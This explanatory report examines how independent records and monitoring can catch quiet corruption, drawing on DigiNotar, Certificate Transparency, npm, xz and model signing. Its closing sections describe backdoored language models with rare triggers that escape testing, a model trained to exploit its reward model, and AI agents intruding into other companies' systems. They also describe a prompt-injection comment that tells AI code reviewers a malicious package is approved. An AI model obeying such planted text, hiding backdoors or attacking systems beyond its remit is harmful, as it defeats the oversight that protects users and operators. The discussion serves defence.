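The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, wants governments to reduce dependence on large technology companies. EFF's *CrowdStrike antitrust and digital monoculture* (2024) argues that decades of weak competition enforcement have left airports, hospitals and banks relying on the same software and therefore exposed to the same bugs. It notes that another CrowdStrike update disrupted computers running two versions of Linux three months before the Windows crash, but hardly anyone noticed because so few organisations used CrowdStrike with those versions.

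EFF proposes tougher antitrust enforcement and interoperability, the ability of rival services to work with one another. In comments to the FTC, EFF (2023) explained that customers stay with one cloud because their staff know its tools and because providers may charge high fees to export data. It suggested open standards, well-documented interfaces, and a requirement that providers with market power work with competitors. It also wanted cloud companies to promise not to use computer-crime or copyright law against rivals that make compatible services. *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026) renewed EFF's call for antitrust and interoperability rules after the outages of November 2026.

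However, large providers can offer lower costs and stronger security. Microsoft cited the security benefits when it warned the FTC against intervening. Carnegie Endowment's *Effects of Cloud Market Concentration* (2022) says it is unclear which market structure is best, and warns that providers everyone depends on may take risks whose consequences would fall on governments and customers. Direct supervision is meant to keep the advantages of large providers while limiting those risks.

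CrowdStrike's failure fits EFF's argument poorly, because EFF accepts that the company was not a monopoly. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Breaking up the largest companies would not have prevented this, because the damage came from who used the product and how deep its access to their machines was. If a cloud company were split in two, both halves would also run the same code, with the same flaws, for years.

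Supervision can start sooner than antitrust cases, which often take years and then go to appeal. A supervisor can also inspect a provider for shared systems that customers cannot see, such as the control software behind several regions. But it depends on the provider for much of its information, and it focuses on the companies already on its list. The FTC could adopt interoperability rules without breaking up any companies, and the EU's Data Act already contains much of what EFF asked for. Interoperability rules complement supervision because a bank can act on a supervisor's warning only if it can switch to another provider.

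EFF's argument about control is stronger. In its comments to the FTC, EFF describes how Amazon made the messaging service Signal stop disguising its traffic, a technique that had helped people in repressive countries get around blocking. Signal complied because it had no good alternative. A supervisor who tested only whether Amazon's cloud stayed online would have found nothing wrong. The same tests would miss an intruder, or an AI agent with an administrator's permissions, who altered customers' pages while the service ran normally. A publisher who can afford to keep a separate copy with another company, and who regularly compares the two, has some chance of detecting the changes.

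## Can monitoring catch quiet corruption?

Monitoring can catch quiet corruption if somebody checks the information against an independent record. Website certificates have had such a record since 2013, and software packages are gradually getting one. No comparable record exists for what chatbots tell people in private.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

In June 2011, an intruder broke into the web servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and by 1 July had reached the machines that issued certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, identified 531 rogue certificates. Anyone with a rogue certificate for google.com could pose as Google to people whose traffic they could redirect, and most browsers would show a normal encrypted connection. Attackers used one against roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran,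 and may have read their email and collected their passwords.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July during a routine check. It cancelled the rogue certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But the Google certificate was missing from its records (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). DigiNotar mostly kept its logs on the machines the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so a clean log could not prove that nothing was wrong.

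The attack came to light because Chrome warned a user in Iran. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. The false Google certificate became public on 28 August, seven weeks after the intruder issued the first rogue one. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which was declared bankrupt on 20 September (Laurie, *Certificate Transparency*). Chrome had no such list for a regional newspaper, so a false certificate for one might never have been noticed.

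### How a transparency log works

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which makes authorities publish the certificates they issue. It uses transparency logs, public records that anyone can read and that operators can add to but not secretly change. Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes the usual process:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
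2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the finished certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
4. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert a website's owner when a certificate for the site appears.

A log uses hashes to show that it has not changed its past entries. Suppose it holds eight certificates, with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈. The log joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair again:

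*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄), and so on.

It then combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄, does the same for the other half, and combines the two halves into a single root hash, which it signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any certificate would change the root.

To prove that the third certificate is included, the log supplies *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The person checking computes *h*₃ from the certificate, combines it with *h*₄, then with *h*₁₂ and then with *h*₅₆₇₈, and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

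A similar proof shows that nothing has disappeared. Suppose a monitor saved the root *h*₁₂₃₄ when the log had four certificates. Once it has eight, the log supplies *h*₅₆₇₈, and the monitor checks that

H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈) = new root.

If the operator had removed or altered any of the first four, the saved root would no longer fit.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show one only to the victim. Independent machines called witnesses make this harder by signing a log's new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If users require signatures from most of a known group of witnesses, the operator would have to corrupt many of them to maintain a second version. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes an early network of 15 such devices and notes that witnesses do not check whether a log's entries are legitimate.

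### Someone has to read the log

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda writes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that logs "are useless without monitoring." Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitoring service, but it did not learn until September 2025 that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public domain name service. All twelve were in public logs, the first since February 2024.

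Cloudflare admits three failures in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters could not handle the number of legitimate certificates, and it had left alerts off for some of its own domains. Its staff then misjudged the first two outside reports. Fina, which issued the certificates, said they were for internal tests. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but it called the discovery lucky because most programs that use its domain name service do not require certificates to be logged.

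Too many alerts can make monitoring useless because people stop reading them. Cloudflare sends certificate alerts for more than 650,000 customer domains, and it used to send one for every routine renewal, up to about six a year for a single certificate. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* reports that one customer gave up reading the alerts and turned them off everywhere. Cloudflare now leaves out certificates that match its own ordering records. This makes the remaining alerts far more useful, but an intruder who ordered a certificate through Cloudflare's own system would probably not trigger an alert.

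### Signing packages and models

The programming language Go has a similar log for packages. Google records the name, version and hash of each package version its servers see, and the standard installation tool checks that a package is in the log before accepting it. A log like this would hinder an attack like the one on Notepad++, where selected users got a malicious update. The attackers would have had to put the malicious version in the public log, where the developer could have found it.

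Sigstore, a set of free tools, does something similar for signatures. It records each signature in a public log and links it to an account or an automated process, so developers do not have to guard a signing key for years. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a stable version of a tool for signing AI models, from a project led by Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Users can check that a model is exactly the one its developer signed. If Hugging Face's intruders had replaced a signed model, anyone who checked its signature would have noticed.

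The guarantee starts only when the developer signs the model. Google (2025) says it assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A model with poisoned training data or a hidden loyalty would still get a valid signature. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists both replaced models and poisoned data among the supply-chain risks of open models, but a signature directly addresses only replaced models.

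A signature also does little for a chatbot's users, who never see the model file. Apple has tried to address this for some of its AI features. It publishes the software of its Private Cloud Compute servers in a transparency log, and iPhones send requests only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. The proof depends on Apple's hardware, but it is much stronger evidence than a promise from the company. Other companies could log their chatbots' standing instructions in the same way, which would be more reliable than copying them to GitHub by hand, as xAI did with Grok's.

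The checking tools can also have flaws. One Sigstore tool let users require evidence from several logs, so that a single corrupted log could not deceive them. Until a fix in 2026, the tool counted entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the rule by itself, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026). Many developers also do not sign their software. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), based on interviews with 17 security practitioners, found that the obstacles included privacy concerns and the difficulty of fitting Sigstore into existing systems.

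### The npm flaw

npm introduced Trusted Publishing in July 2025 so that package maintainers would no longer need long-lived passwords that thieves could steal. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package. When that repository's release program runs, GitHub gives it a signed token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish that expires within minutes. npm also attaches a build record, a signed statement of where and how the package was built.

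The security company Bloom found that npm recognised a repository by its name, although GitHub gives each one a permanent number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could often create a new one with the old name and publish to the maintainer's package. The false release came with a valid build record, which named the attacker's repository. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that the affected packages had more than a million downloads a month. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), repositories that had already published a version were safe because npm checked their permanent numbers from then on.

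Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Permission for a repository now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes something in that time. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw first. It let strangers publish packages through a system meant to show where packages came from, and it could have affected many unrelated projects at once.

Attackers have also misused Trusted Publishing without exploiting a flaw in it. On 9 September 2026, someone with a maintainer's stolen access changed the source of an npm package and let the normal release process publish it. The malicious version was the latest one for about 36 minutes and had a valid build record. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes the security company CloudSEK: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source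 was honest." The record was still useful afterwards because it identified the exact change the attacker had made.

npm has added other checks. Maintainers can have releases held for their approval, and since September they can approve one only after a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). But InfoQ (2026) notes that npm's strongest protections are still optional and that adoption is uneven. People may also look at fewer packages themselves. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 350 packages a month on a typical developer's computer, though it sells protection against this risk and its figure comes from its own customers.

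### Proof of origin for photographs

Content credentials apply the same idea to photographs, video and sound. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations developed the standard behind them through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that supports the standard signs a hash of each photograph, along with details such as the time and the device. An editing program can add a signed list of changes. A reader's software can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since.

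Suppose a photographer takes a genuine picture of a factory fire in 2024, and someone publishes it in 2026 as a picture of a new fire. The signature is still valid, and only a reader who checks the date in the credentials will notice. If the photographer staged the scene, the credentials will not reveal it.

The signing device can be at fault too. In 2025, a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken if the user loaded the picture through the multiple-exposure feature. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. Missing credentials are weak evidence that a picture is false, because most pictures never had any and many websites remove them when they resize an image. Credentials are most useful to a publisher who wants to prove that a picture is its own.

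### Half a second

xz is a compression program that most Linux systems include. The attacker who won its maintainer's trust became a maintainer too, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor that could give access to other people's servers. A signature would not have helped, because the attacker had the right to sign releases.

Andres Freund, a database engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine was using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the altered version of xz and 0.299 seconds with the old one. He had also seen odd memory errors, and he traced both problems to xz. He published the finding on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

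The attacker had taken care to avoid discovery. The backdoor stayed inactive under some of the tools programmers use to examine software, and the attacker used the second release to try to fix the errors the first had caused. The delay came from a slow search through the computer's memory each time the login program started. With a faster search, the backdoor might have reached ordinary servers around the world.

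Routine checks could have caught part of the backdoor. One line that activated it was in the released package but not in the public source code, so a program that rebuilt the package from that code and compared the two would have found a difference. But most of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The attacker could have put the activating line there too, where other programmers could have seen it but might not have understood it.

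### Testing a model from outside

A watchdog could check a chatbot by asking it the same questions every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This would probably have caught the 2025 edit to Grok, which affected questions about baseball. Because a model's answers vary, the watchdog has to ask each question several times and look for a change in the overall pattern. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used such a method on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published models. A company may have an innocent reason for this, such as compressing a model to save money.

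Comparing providers' answers can reveal a change that affects only one of them, but it can miss the many errors that models from different companies share. A watchdog should use ordinary accounts and wording, because a corrupted provider could recognise a tester and send the questions to an uncorrupted model.

None of this is likely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a share *r* of possible questions contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of *N* random test questions does is

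1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

If a corrupted model misbehaves only on a trigger found in one question in a million, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million questions. If the trigger is a secret string of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and trying them all at 10,000 a night would take about 57,000 years. Comparing the model's answers with those of a clean model at another company would not help, because both models would answer the test questions normally.

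Outside auditors can do better if the company gives them more access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only one that could query the model but not see its weights or training data. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the hidden objective affected many kinds of answers. A backdoor with a secret trigger would leave far fewer clues, and a company that suspected nothing might not search as hard.

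An attacker eventually has to use the trigger, and a provider that monitors what its models do for real users might see the harmful behaviour then.

### A thousand false alarms

Scanning every upload runs into the same problem as filtering training data for poison. Suppose a package registry receives 1 million uploads, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises

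10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,010 alarms,

and only about 10 of them are real. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare enough. At 20 minutes each, the alarms would take nine people a full week to check.

| Detector | Malicious uploads caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
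| As described | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Catches every malicious upload | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Raises a tenth as many false alarms | 9.9 | 100 | 9.0% |
| Followed by an independent check of the same quality | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Followed by a check that repeats half the false alarms | 9.8 | 500 | 1.9% |

Catching the last 1% of malicious uploads hardly changes the reviewers' work. A second check helps a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both scanners flag unusual but harmless code, reviewers would still have hundreds of false alarms.

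The 99% figure is also optimistic when the attacker is determined, because they can try different versions on a copy of the scanner until one passes. A registry can use its reviewers' time better by starting with the most popular packages, where one malicious release would reach the most people. That leaves obscure packages less protected, including some that popular ones depend on.

### AI as the monitor

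AI can take over much of this checking, because a model can read a thousand alerts in minutes at any hour. A language model that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face discover OpenAI's agents in its systems. Models can also look for things that simple rules miss, such as a program change that does not match its description.

An AI monitor may share blind spots with the system it watches. Using the same model to write and review code is especially risky, because a backdoor in that model could affect both jobs. Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's false belief that it was in a simulation, although nobody had tampered with either.

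The monitor also reads text that an attacker may have written. An attacker could add a comment to a malicious package telling AI reviewers that the security team has already approved it. Some models would ignore this, but the attacker can keep trying different wordings. Simple checks, such as comparing a file's hash with the one in a public log, don't have this weakness. It is safer to use them wherever a trusted original exists and to keep AI for cases that need judgement.

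An operator can measure how well a monitor works by regularly planting harmless fakes, such as a test package with a disguised backdoor, and counting how many the monitor catches. The result covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of. The monitor also needs limits, because software that can block or delete things on millions of machines is another single point of failure, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024.

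### Duties to report

Companies that discover an attack do not always tell those affected. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using, and severe incidents affecting their products' security, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and they must also tell affected users. Severe incidents include threats to the integrity of important data, so secret alterations can count.

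Other laws cover different companies:

| Law | Who reports | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Clouds, content delivery networks, search engines and other important services | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident |
| EU DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident |
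| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The AI laws are poorly suited to quiet corruption. Under SB 53, an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A company that found its chatbot had been giving slightly slanted answers for months might reasonably conclude that neither law required a report. The Cyber Resilience Act has a different gap. It places the reporting duty on the maker of the affected product, so it does not require an AI developer whose agents attack another company, as OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, to tell that company.

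Quick reporting could have made a large difference in 2011. DigiNotar found rogue certificates on 19 July, but use of the false Google certificate did not rise sharply until 4 August, according to Prins. A warning within 24 hours would have given browser makers two weeks to stop trusting DigiNotar. NIS2 now requires such companies to give a warning within 24 hours. But that period starts only when a company learns of an incident, and most of these laws contain little about how hard it must look for altered information.
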